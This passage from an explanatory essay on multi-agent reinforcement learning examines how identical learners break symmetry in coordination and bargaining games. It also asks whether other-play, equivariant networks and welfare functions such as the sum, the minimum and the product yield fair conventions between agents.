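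Errors inside the learning algorithm can have a similar effect. Many methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the agent is doing, and use those estimates to guide the policy. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), which studies games where all players share one reward, notes that asymmetric errors in the critic will lead the policy to break the game's symmetry.

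### When an equal outcome was available

In Bach or Stravinsky, the players can't both get their favourite. The prisoner's dilemma has an equal outcome that is good for both, but identical learners can still end up unequal. If both players cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) modelled two players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely. Each player's strategy is its probability of cooperating after the other has cooperated and its probability of cooperating after the other has defected. Both players adjust these probabilities by the same rule, each raising its own long-run payoff as if the other's strategy were fixed. Fujimoto and Kaneko ran this rule from 10,000 evenly spaced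 starting points. Some runs reached full cooperation and some full defection. Many others stopped in between, and in almost all of the stable states there, one player earned more than the other.

In the most unequal of these states, the exploiting player cooperates a quarter of the time and earns 3.25 per round, while the exploited player cooperates two thirds of the time and earns about 1.17. Together they earn 4.42, compared with 6 under full cooperation. The exploiter cooperates with probability 3/8 after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. Against that strategy, the exploited player would earn 1 by always defecting and 1.125 by always cooperating, so 1.17 is the best it can do. The exploiter cannot improve its payoff either, since it would earn 3 by always cooperating and about 3.22 by always defecting.

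These unequal states are stable only if defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector. With the payoffs above, the gains are 2 and 1. The exploiter mostly faces cooperation, so it has more to gain from defecting than the exploited player, who mostly faces defection. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4.5, the gain against a cooperator fell to 0.5 and the unequal states were no longer stable, which left only full cooperation and full defection.

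The learning rule contains no randomness, so the starting strategies determine the outcome, but their effect is hard to predict. In one set of runs, where the payoff for mutual cooperation was 3.25, player 1 always started with a 90 percent chance of cooperating after cooperation and a 10 percent chance after defection. Player 2 started with the same 90 percent chance, and Fujimoto and Kaneko varied only its chance of cooperating after defection. At 10 percent, the players reached full cooperation. At 25 percent, player 1 ended up exploiting player 2, which had become too forgiving. At 65 percent, player 2 began to punish defection more during training, and cooperation recovered. At 70 percent, this punishment went further, and player 2 ended up exploiting player 1.

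The model is much simpler than a neural network. Its players evaluate their payoffs exactly and remember only the other player's last move. But it shows that one side can exploit the other without having more ability or a better position.

The learning algorithm's settings can also affect which outcome the agents reach. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the size of each policy update can change how often agents reach a cooperative equilibrium or one where both always defect, without changing the equilibria. Such a setting can make unequal outcomes more or less frequent, but cannot by itself favour player 1 in a symmetric game if both players use the same setting and each pair of starting policies is as likely as the same pair with the players swapped.

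### Stuck with an early split

Bargaining over money has an obvious equal solution, half each. *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games* (Freeborn, 2022) simulates two identical learners who repeatedly divide one unit of a resource. Each demands a share. If the demands total at most 1, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Each learner keeps a list of possible demands and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. After a successful round, it adds the share it received to the weight of the demand it made. For example, if a demand of 0.3 with weight 1 succeeds, its weight rises to 1.3. At first the list holds only "everything", "nothing" and an option to invent a new demand at random. All three start with weight 1, and the weight of the invention option never grows.

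Freeborn ran this 10,000 times, for 100,000 rounds each. Player 1's reward minus player 2's averaged 0.00 across all runs, but the gap between them within a run averaged 0.20. The average reward was 0.42, so the luckier player received about 0.52 on average and the other about 0.32. The remaining 0.16 was lost to demands that were too high or too low.

A player who falls behind early has trouble catching up. Suppose player 1 has built up a large weight on demanding 0.6. Player 2 then gets nothing whenever it asks for more than 0.4, so it learns to ask for less, and player 1 has no reason to lower its demand. Inventing a new demand could change this, but invention becomes rare. After 100,000 rounds at an average reward of 0.42, a player's demands have a combined weight of about 42,000, so the chance of trying a new one is about 1 in 42,000 per round.

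Freeborn, in *Efficiency and Fairness Trade-offs in Two Player Bargaining Games*, later tested whether forgetting would free the players from these traps. In the baseline, a similar model run for 10,000 rounds, the players shared out 78 percent of the resource and scored 0.81 for fairness, where 1 means equal rewards. In one variant, each player had some chance every round of losing up to one unit of weight from a randomly picked demand. With a 12 percent chance, the players shared out 90 percent of the resource, but fairness fell to 0.74. Rare forgetting can erase one player's high demands before they become established and leave the other's intact. With a 46 percent chance, both players lost high demands this way, and they did better than the baseline on both measures, sharing out 86 percent and scoring 0.97 for fairness. At 100 percent, the players could not retain anything they learned.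 Their rewards were equal, but they shared out only about a third of the resource, the same as with random demands.

### Is an even lottery over seeds fair?

Freeborn's first model is close to an even lottery. Each player has an expected payoff of 0.42 before a run, but one usually ends up well ahead of the other. A developer who trained a bargaining model this way could correctly say that the procedure favours neither side.

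There is a reasonable case that an even draw is fair enough. When the players of Bach or Stravinsky meet once and share no signal, both do better with the draw than with equal payoffs. The draw is also independent of who the players are, as it should be when their claims are equal. If buyers complain that the model favours sellers, we can answer that buyers had the same chance and that nobody chose the result.

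The problem is that one draw settles every game. Over a thousand games, separate coin tosses would keep player 2's total near 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 16, whereas a single seed makes it 2,000 or 3,000. A fair draw doesn't become unfair once we know who won, but continuing to apply its result is a separate decision. If a new draw for each game would take almost no effort, the developer needs a reason to keep the old one, and its fairness at the time is a weak reason.

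The defence is even weaker when nobody had to lose, as in the earlier case of a lottery whose winner takes both of two equal items. Freeborn's players could have taken half each, and Fujimoto and Kaneko's could have earned more in total by cooperating. Reddi and Vinnicombe's agents could in principle take turns going straight.

When a game requires one side to give way, a developer can often replace the single draw with many without retraining. Swapping the roles and the names of the concerts turns a policy that always goes to Bach into one that always goes to Stravinsky. A coin toss before each game can then decide which version both players use, so each role averages 2.5. This works if the developer runs both sides, as in the marketplace, or if both sides can see the coin and agree to follow it. It does not work against a separately built program that always goes to Bach, because half the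 tosses would send the players to different concerts. In that case a fixed convention may be the best option, and an even lottery is a defensible way to choose one if the developer commits to the result before seeing it.

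## Does other-play make conventions fair?

Two programs from separate training runs may have settled on different concerts, and then they never meet. Zero-shot coordination is the task of training agents that can work with a stranger at the first attempt. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for this, other-play, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Its only change to self-play is to relabel the partner's policy at random during training, using relabellings that leave the game the same. An agent trained this way gains nothing from a convention that rests on arbitrary names. The Bach and Stravinsky conventions are relabelled versions of each other, so other-play might seem to get rid of both.

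### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pick the same lever, they each earn what it pays, and otherwise they earn nothing. When every lever pays 1, strangers can only guess, so they earn 0.1 on average. In a second version of the game, one of the levers pays 0.9 instead.

A pair trained together through self-play settles on any one of the nine levers that still give a reward of 1, and earns 1. But two agents from separate runs pick the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. Other-play leads to the 0.9 lever, which stands out as red did in the colour game, so agents from any two runs earn 0.9 together. Hu and colleagues found this pattern when they trained agents both ways with 30 seeds.

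To state the method exactly, write J(π₁, π₂) for the expected reward when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Other-play looks for the pair with the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the game's symmetries φ. A symmetry here is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, and φ(π₂) is player 2's policy after the relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay 1 and leave the 0.9 lever where it is.

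This average equals the score of two players who each relabel their own policy independently at random. To prove this, Hu and colleagues note that applying the same relabelling ψ to both players changes nothing, so J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂))). If φ is equally likely to be any of the symmetries, so is φ followed by ψ, whatever ψ is. Player 2's total relabelling is therefore independent of player 1's. An agent that always pulls one particular 1-point lever scores as if it had picked among the nine at random. If both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability w, they score 0.9w² + (1 − w)²/9, which is highest at w = 1.

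The method also helps in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Its five colours are interchangeable. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs. Other-play raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32 and left the average with training partners almost unchanged. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with a stronger other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

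In all these games the players receive the same reward, so no convention can favour one player over another. The only possible failure is a failure to coordinate.

### Letting the players trade places

The symmetry of Bach or Stravinsky swaps the players as well as the concerts, whereas Hu and colleagues' symmetries keep each player in place. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) widened the definition to allow swaps of players, but only for games with a common reward. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026), each agent has its own reward. The agents guess a hidden fact and earn points both for being right and for agreeing with their neighbours, but the symmetry swaps the two possible guesses, not the agents.

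Combining the two extensions gives a version of other-play for Bach or Stravinsky. Neither team tested that combination, so any claim about its effects is an inference.

Suppose a policy chooses Bach with probability p as player 1 and q as player 2. The swap turns "Bach as player 2" into "Stravinsky as player 1". Under other-play, player 1 follows the original policy half the time and the swapped one half the time, so it chooses Bach with probability (p + 1 − q)/2. Player 2 chooses Stravinsky with the same probability. The two players therefore choose their own favourites equally often, whatever p and q are, as they would if the policy could not see its role. This removes the lopsided outcomes, but it also removes about half the total payoff, as hiding the roles does. Each player earns 1.25 with a shared reward and slightly less with own-reward training.

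Even this equality can depend on keeping the random swaps on after training. A policy that always chooses Bach has p = q = 1, so each player insists with probability 1/2. That is the best value under a shared reward, so training does not push the policy away from it. If the developer turns off the swaps once training ends, the model chooses Bach every time and the payoffs are 3 and 2 again. Seier and colleagues kept the relabelling on when they evaluated their agents, because using it only in training can result in unintended conventions.

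### Building the symmetry into the network

A developer can avoid that risk by making the network equivariant, which means that relabelling its input by a symmetry always relabels its output in the same way. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a way to make any network equivariant, even after training, in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022). For each symmetry, the program relabels the input, runs the network and undoes the relabelling on the output. It then averages the results. They proved that the averaged network is equivariant whatever its parameters are, provided the symmetries form a group (a set closed under combining and reversing them).

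In Hanabi, they combined this with a form of other-play that used only ten of the 120 colour permutations. Agents from different runs averaged 16.08 points together and lost all their lives in 19.7 percent of games, compared with 15.32 points and 30.8 percent for Hu and colleagues' agents.

Equivariance guarantees only consistent treatment. Muglich and colleagues note that a policy that acts uniformly at random is also equivariant. If policies output probabilities and the symmetries include swapping the players, averaging an always-Bach policy over those symmetries gives each concert a probability of one half. The swaps can then be turned off, but each player still earns only 1.25.

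Other-play and equivariant networks both require the developer to list the symmetries in advance. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that no list is necessary in games with a common reward if training includes a large enough bonus for random behaviour. In the paper's idealised model of learning, every starting point then leads to the same policy, which respects all the symmetries but can perform very poorly.

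Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, used equivariance to make a team fairer. In their simulation, three pursuers chase an evader and share the reward for catching it. With ordinary training, two pursuers learned to herd the evader towards a third, which made most of the captures. The researchers then required the joint policy to be equivariant when pursuers trade places. They proved that this equalises the distribution of captures if the pursuers are identical and their starting positions are interchangeable, and the captures evened out in the simulation.

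Fairness reduced the team's success more when the task was harder. When the pursuers were as fast as the evader, the reduction was small. When their speed dropped below about 90 percent of the evader's, the equivariant team's success rate fell much faster than the ordinary team's, because slow pursuers need to divide up the work and the constraint prevents this. A softer version, which penalises differences between the pursuers' actions without forbidding them, preserved more of the success rate with some loss of equality.

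### Does a coin help?

Flipping a coin to choose the concert raises the payoffs of hidden-role players to 2.5 each, and it can do the same under other-play. The swap exchanges the concert names on the coin along with the players and the concerts, so the rule "go to the named concert" stays the same.

This works only if the developer leaves out another symmetry. The coin doesn't affect the payoffs, so swapping its two faces while leaving the concerts alone also preserves the game. If the developer includes that relabelling, an agent that follows the coin meets a partner that reads it backwards half the time, and each player's average payoff returns to 1.25. The coin therefore helps only if "Bach" on it means the same concert to both players, and other-play was meant to avoid relying on shared labels of this kind.

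Seier and colleagues encountered this symmetry when they rewarded agents only for agreeing with one another. The agents could agree by all guessing towards their private clues about the hidden fact or by all guessing away from them. Both conventions earned the same reward, and other-play didn't rule out either. The researchers wanted agreement to come from communication, so they removed the clues. In a bargaining problem, a developer would want to keep such a signal, but would still have to make sure that everyone reads it the same way.

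### When several policies tie

Treutlein and colleagues showed that this kind of tie is a general weakness of other-play. In their example, two players choose between two levers twice, seeing each other's first choice before making the second. They gain 1 point in a round if they match and lose 1 if they don't. Under other-play they must choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again either by both repeating their choice or by both switching levers.

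Both policies earn 0.5 on average over the two rounds, and no policy scores higher under other-play. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, a match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. Hu and colleagues assumed there was only one best policy when they argued that other-play is the best method for strangers.

Treutlein and colleagues propose a shared tie-breaker as the remedy. Each developer trains several policies, scores them with a function that all developers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. In their experiments, the function was a neural network with fixed random parameters, which turned records of play into numbers after the original labels were removed. When each developer chose among up to 32 policies, agents from separate runs came close to the best possible score. The researchers proved that other-play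 with tie-breaking is optimal for strangers who share an algorithm but no labels.

They were still dissatisfied with it, because developers who can agree on an arbitrary scoring function have already coordinated in a way that zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out. They suggested a stricter test in which developers share only high-level ideas and write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, approximated this test by varying the details of one program. The differences in code did little harm, at least in the cooperative game Yokai, where other-play agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version of the program and 4.85 with partners from the other ten versions.

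Ties become a question of fairness once the players' interests differ. Suppose two players face Bach or Stravinsky twice, with no coin. Each insists on its favourite with probability 1/2 in the first round, and they meet half the time. After a meeting they can both go to the same concert again, which gives one player 6 points in total and the other 4, or they can switch to the other concert, which gives them 5 each. The sum is 10 either way, so other-play with a shared reward cannot separate the two policies. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a preference for simplicity could justify repeating in the lever game. In Bach or Stravinsky, the same preference would select the less equal policy. (Chance decides afresh in each encounter who gets the 6, so neither role has a lasting advantage.)

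Own-reward training can favour the equal policy, because the players compete less over the first round when less depends on it. If a first meeting decides both concerts, each player insists with probability 0.63 in equilibrium, they meet 47 percent of the time and each earns 2.97 in total. If they will switch afterwards, each insists with probability 0.5, they meet half the time and each earns 3.1. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) analyses repeated games of this kind, in which players randomise until they happen to choose different actions and then follow a convention. When the players' interests coincide, several conventions are equally good, but with a slight conflict of interest there is often a single best one. According to the paper's abstract, that convention is egalitarian, which makes coordination more likely.

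Symmetry also reduces the players' payoffs less in a longer relationship, since they lose only the rounds before their first meeting. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (2014) shows that for patient players, using the same strategy hardly restricts the payoffs they could reach. So players can use their history instead of the coin, but other-play does not ensure that they use it to take turns.

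### When the players cannot trade places

Other-play can act only on a game's symmetries, and a very small change to the game can remove them. Suppose player 1's payoff at Bach rises from 3 to 3.01. Swapping the players and the concerts no longer restores the original table, so the only symmetry left is the relabelling that changes nothing. With only that relabelling, other-play is identical to self-play, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Expected Return Symmetries*. The agents can then learn to go to Bach every time, so a difference of 0.01 between the roles allows a gap of 1.01 between the players' payoffs (3.01 and 2).

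In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, two players try to match levers for two rounds, and in a third round one of them has an extra task to do alone. The task doesn't affect the first two rounds, but it makes the players distinguishable. If they fail to match in the first round, the best policies under other-play have one particular player switch levers while the other stays. Treutlein and colleagues consider this choice of player arbitrary and would prefer both to randomise. The choice disadvantages neither player here because they share a common reward. In a bargaining problem, a similar rule could make the player in the same role give way every time.

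A developer could treat nearly equal roles as equal, but would have to specify how similar they must be. Tewolde and colleagues leave a general treatment of approximate symmetries to future work. Another option is to give the agents more to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds a signal based on what the agents are both attending to, which remains informative in games without any symmetry. Such a signal can help a buyer and a seller settle on the same price, but it doesn't identify a fair one. Other-play can't identify one either, because it removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels, and "buyer" and "seller" are not arbitrary when the two have different costs, information and moves.

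## What is an impartial convention when the roles differ?

A buyer and a seller cannot trade places as the players of Bach or Stravinsky can. Stastny and colleagues give a second version of the game that has the same difficulty, because player 1 has more at stake:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

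Player 1 still prefers Bach and player 2 still prefers Stravinsky, so this is a bargaining problem. But if we swap the players, one concert has payoffs of 1 and 4, and no renaming of the concerts restores the original table. We can no longer ask whether a convention stays the same under the swap, because the swap produces a different game.

We can still ask whether the standard we use to judge conventions is impartial. A welfare function is impartial if it gives payoffs of 4 and 1 the same score as 1 and 4. The sum, the minimum and the product all pass this test. In the symmetric game all three select the fair coin toss, but here they select different outcomes:

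| | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both at Bach** | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| **Both at Stravinsky** | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| **Fair coin** | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

There is a reasonable argument for each choice. The sum is highest at Bach because moving there from Stravinsky gives player 1 two more points and player 2 one fewer. The minimum is highest at Stravinsky because player 2, who gets less than player 1 at Bach, gets twice as much at Stravinsky. The product depends on proportional changes and is highest with the coin. Moving from Stravinsky to the coin raises player 1's payoff by half and lowers player 2's by a quarter, which increases the product. Moving from the coin to Bach raises player 1's payoff by a third and lowers player 2's by a third, which reduces it.

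### What impartiality can still rule out

Some conventions score worse than an alternative under every impartial welfare function whose score rises when both players gain. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with one equilibrium that pays player 1 15 and player 2 10, and another that pays them 1 and 11. Player 2 prefers the second. An impartial function must score 1 and 11 the same as 11 and 1, and both players do better with 15 and 10 than with 11 and 1, so the first equilibrium scores higher.

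We can't use this argument to choose between payoffs of 4 and 1 and payoffs of 2 and 2. Whichever player gets the 4, switching from one pair to the other raises one player's payoff and lowers the other's. The developer has to decide how much more a point is worth to the player who has less.

The generalized Gini welfare function makes that decision explicit. It sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that putting all the weight on the lowest payoff gives Rawls's maximin rule, while equal weights give the sum. Suppose the lower payoff has weight 1 and the higher payoff has weight w. Bach scores 1 + 4w and Stravinsky scores 2 + 2w, so Bach wins if w is above 1/2. Setting w to 0.6 therefore selects Bach and setting it to 0.4 selects Stravinsky,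 although both standards are impartial.

The result can also depend on whether the program averages the payoffs before or after it applies the welfare function. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training should apply the function to the expected payoffs. If we average each role's payoffs over the coin toss first, the product is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. If the program instead computes the product after every game, it gets 4 × 1 = 4 on heads and 2 × 2 = 4 on tails, so using the coin doesn't raise the number the policy is trained on. As with any test of fairness after training, the average should cover the games of one finished model, not separate training runs.

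### Payoffs in different units

Halving all of player 1's payoffs does not change which of its actions is better, so its choices stay the same. But the players' payoffs are now 2 and 1 at one concert and 1 and 2 at the other, so the game is symmetric and every impartial welfare function selects the fair coin. The original game is asymmetric only if a point for player 1 is worth as much as a point for player 2.

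The product selects the coin in both versions, since halving one player's payoffs halves every product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get, also selects the coin. Those maximums are 4 and 2, and the coin gives each player 75 percent of its maximum. As Stastny and colleagues explain, people who want a standard that ignores units usually believe that we cannot compare one person's utility with another's. Using the sum requires that we can. If the payoffs are dollars paid to two equally wealthy people, the comparison is easy, and a standard that ignores units does not account for player 1 having twice as much at stake.

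The economist Ken Binmore's theory of fairness runs into the same problem. Binmore holds that people who settle an everyday matter fairly are working out what they would agree to if chance reassigned their identities after the negotiation, which is close to what happens to a policy in role-symmetric training. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, discusses Binmore's example of Adam and Eve, who are choosing one of ten places to meet. If they fail to meet, they get 4 and 2. Three of the places are serious candidates:

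| Place | Adam and Eve get | Gain over not meeting | Sum of payoffs | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sixth** | 28, 26 | 24, 24 | 54 | 576 |
| **Seventh** | 34, 22 | 30, 20 | 56 | **600** |
| **Eighth** | 40, 18 | 36, 16 | **58** | 576 |

The sixth place gives the two players equal gains, the seventh has the highest product of gains and the eighth has the highest sum. Binmore thinks two rational players with equal bargaining power would reach the seventh without appealing to fairness, so a high product may reflect hard bargaining more than justice.

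Even when Adam and Eve imagine a random reassignment of their roles, they still have to know how a point for one compares with a point for the other. Binmore makes this comparison with "social indices", numbers that rescale each person's payoffs and differ between cultures. Changing these indices changes the place that Adam and Eve choose. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the equivalent numbers by writing the reward function for each role, perhaps without thinking of them as a judgement about fairness.

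Biologists have mostly avoided this difficulty. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* observes that other models of how fairness evolved equate fairness with equality. It also cites Ehud Kalai, who proved in 1977 that bargainers will keep their gains in fixed proportions from one situation to the next, but admitted that finding the right proportions was the harder problem.

### Negotiators trained on different standards

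Two companies could each train a negotiating program on a reasonable standard and find that the programs cannot reach a deal with each other. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and tested for it in four games. Two were social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off when all do so. These were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player can collect its own coins or harm the other player by taking theirs. Each has one obvious way to cooperate. The other two games were asymmetric bargaining problems. One was a repeated version of the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, and the other was a new version of the Coin Game on a grid.

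In the new version, two coins appear at a time. The players can take the cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, while only the player whose colour matches the disagreement coin can take it. The total reward is highest if they always take the cooperation coin, but one player then benefits more. A standard that penalises inequality lets the other player occasionally take a disagreement coin without retaliation.

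The researchers used two kinds of learner. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) accounts for how its policy updates will affect the other player's next learning step, but has no explicit welfare function. amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat) trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a separate punishment policy, which it switches to when the other player seems to defect. Some amTFT agents maximised the sum of the rewards, and others the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

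To avoid favouring either standard, the researchers scored each pair under both, on a scale from failed cooperation (0) to the best possible result (1), and kept the higher score. In the social dilemmas, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, pairs trained together did well, pairs from separate runs with the same standard did slightly worse, and pairs with different standards did much worse. LOLA agents from separate runs also did poorly together in the repeated concert game, because different runs settled on different concerts.

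In the new Coin Game, pairs of amTFT agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the sum and 0.95 when both penalised inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which role held which standard. The low score probably occurs when each agent's standard favours its own role. The agent that gains more from the cooperation coin would then see the other take a disagreement coin and punish it. Stastny and colleagues found that agents mistook principled behaviour for defection in this way. In the 0.92 arrangement, each agent would concede more than its partner asks for.

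These figures are for agents that had learned what their developers intended. In the concert game, some amTFT runs trained on the sum learned to go to Stravinsky, and the researchers discarded them. With LOLA, nearly all the usable policies in the new Coin Game were close to the egalitarian outcome, so the standards classed as different there were nearly the same. This selection is reasonable for studying what happens when standards clash, but it means we cannot use the study to estimate how often training ends at each convention.

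The discarded runs also show that choosing a welfare function does not guarantee reaching the outcome that maximizes it. If the players choose Bach with probabilities p and q, their total payoff is 5pq + 4(1 − p)(1 − q). When player 2 chooses Bach less than 4/9 of the time, player 1 raises the total by choosing Stravinsky, and vice versa. A run that starts with both probabilities below 4/9 can therefore settle on Stravinsky, with a total of 4, although Bach would give 5.

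### Agents that can change their standard

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one standard. The agent starts with one welfare function from a list. If the other player appears to be following a different one from the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the welfare functions on the list.

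Making one agent norm-adaptive helped considerably. In the mixed pair that scored 0.12, replacing the agent that maximised the sum with a norm-adaptive one raised the score to 0.91, and replacing the other agent instead raised it to 0.69. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no welfare function in common.

But a flexible agent can lose out to a stubborn one. Suppose player 1's developer can build an agent that insists on the sum or one that is flexible, and player 2's developer can build one that insists on the minimum or one that is flexible. If two flexible agents end up at each concert half the time, and we ignore the rounds they lose while settling, the payoffs are:

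| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 insists on the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The developers are now playing a game of chicken, so the bargaining problem has moved from the agents to the people who build them.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can remove this conflict entirely. Suppose player 1's policy belongs to the Bach equilibrium and player 2's to the Stravinsky equilibrium. Player 1 can get at most 2, its payoff in the Stravinsky equilibrium, because by definition a player cannot gain by departing from an equilibrium alone. For the same reason, player 2 can get at most 1, its payoff in the Bach equilibrium. Flexible agents that average 3 and 1.5 exceed both limits, so their policies cannot be in equilibrium, and somebody can exploit them. Policies that stay in equilibrium can also do much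 worse than the limits. For example, two agents with different standards can end up punishing each other forever if each permanently punishes any departure from its own standard.

The experiments gave every agent full knowledge of the other player's rewards. Companies that train negotiating agents separately may have different simulators, and they often have reasons to hide what they want. A norm-adaptive agent would then find it harder to tell whether the other side really has a different standard or is only pretending to.

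### Equal rewards as a misleading target

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show in *Fairness over Equality* that training agents to dislike unequal rewards, in order to avoid choosing a standard, can go wrong when the agents differ. In their first example, two prisoners can stay silent or betray each other, and the second prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the second betrays the first, the second serves five years and the first serves three. A program that compares the sentences would classify the betrayer as the victim because the betrayer's sentence is longer.

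Their correction compares each agent's result with the range of its own results, using

(result − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The first prisoner can get zero to three years, and the second can get five to eight. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer now scores 1 and the silent one scores 0. If both stay silent, both score 0.67, so neither seems to have reason to complain.

Demir and colleagues made two further changes. They gave each type of agent its own weight for the fairness penalty, so that agents with more influence face a stricter standard, and let agents learn about others' rewards only from agents they can see. They applied all three changes to two existing methods. Inequity aversion lowers an agent's reward when it is ahead of or behind the others. Social value orientation lowers an agent's reward when the ratio between the others' rewards and its own departs from a target,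 here equality.

In one test version of the Coin Game, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Without a fairness penalty, the agents took each other's coins and their average return fell to about zero. The original inequity aversion produced some cooperation, while the corrected version led both agents to collect only their own coins.

In the second test, ten agents harvested apples that grow back only if some are left nearby, and an agent could zap another out of the game for 25 steps. Half the agents earned three times as much per apple as the others. Under the original inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, both types zapped equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game because the low earners had learned to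 target them, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap. Both problems disappeared with the corrected methods, and both types cooperated more.

Demir and colleagues ran each condition ten times, which is enough to show differences this large. But they changed several things at once and set the weights by hand. In the Coin Game with inequity aversion, for example, they used a weight of 12 for the high earner and 4 for the low earner. It is therefore hard to know how much of the improvement came from comparing each agent with its own range.

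That comparison also contains a judgement about fairness. If we apply it to the concert game, the players score 1 and 0.5 at Bach, and 0.5 and 1 at Stravinsky. Player 1's higher stakes no longer count, so the game becomes symmetric and the coin toss becomes the impartial choice. The comparison is a sensible way to detect betrayal, because an earlier conviction is not evidence of who betrayed whom. It is less convincing as a way to divide benefits. Two agents that each collect only their own coins are equal by this measure even though one earns three times as much per coin, and someone who cares about the poorer agent may find that unfair.

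### What playing every role can contribute

Role-symmetric training helps here by giving a policy the rewards of both roles. The program can then calculate each role's range of rewards, its average reward and what it would lose if the players failed to meet. An agent that has only played the buyer has to estimate the seller's rewards without having received them. These calculations are only as accurate as the simulated rewards, though, and playing both roles does not show how a point in one compares with a point in the other.

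The experience does not determine a standard either. Under own-reward training, both concerts remain stable, so the outcome again depends on where a run starts and how the agents learn. This is one reason reaching an equilibrium is too weak a goal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists the inadequacy of Nash equilibrium as a learning target among the places where the parallel between game theory and reinforcement learning fails.

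Shared-reward training ranks conventions by the sum of the players' payoffs. The two concerts have equal sums in the symmetric game, but in the asymmetric game a policy that plays each role half the time averages 2.5 at Bach, 2.25 with the coin and 2 at Stravinsky. Training therefore rewards it most for Bach, which Harsanyi's average-utility chooser would also pick. People who actually alternate between the roles should welcome this, since each of them averages 2.5 instead of the 2 they would get at Stravinsky, but someone who is always player 2 gets 1 instead of 2.

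A developer who wants a different result has to train with a different welfare function. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes one way to do this, in which a separate learning program, the mediator, decides who moves first in each round to maximise a fairness measure chosen in advance by the designer. In Bach or Stravinsky, the first player to move goes to its own favourite concert and the other follows. If the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are (2, 1) at player 1's favourite concert and (1, 2) at player 2's, a mediator that maximises the lower of the two players' totals lets them take turns. If the payoffs are instead (4, 1) and (2, 2), that mediator should always let player 2 go first. With these second payoffs, a mediator that maximises the sum of the totals should always choose player 1, and one that maximises their product should let the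 players alternate.

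## Does a shared policy learn the easier role better?

A shared policy often learns the easier role better, even when both roles get the same amount of practice. The same parameters can play one role well and the other badly, and the gap can widen as training goes on. This gap is in skill, unlike the payoff gap under the Bach convention.

### How one role pulls ahead

In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to play tag. One network plays both the pursuer and the evader, and its input includes the role. The pursuer wins by coming within half a metre of the evader, and the evader wins if time runs out first. Pursuing was far easier to learn. Without any correction, the pursuer improved much faster and was winning consistently after several hundred rounds.

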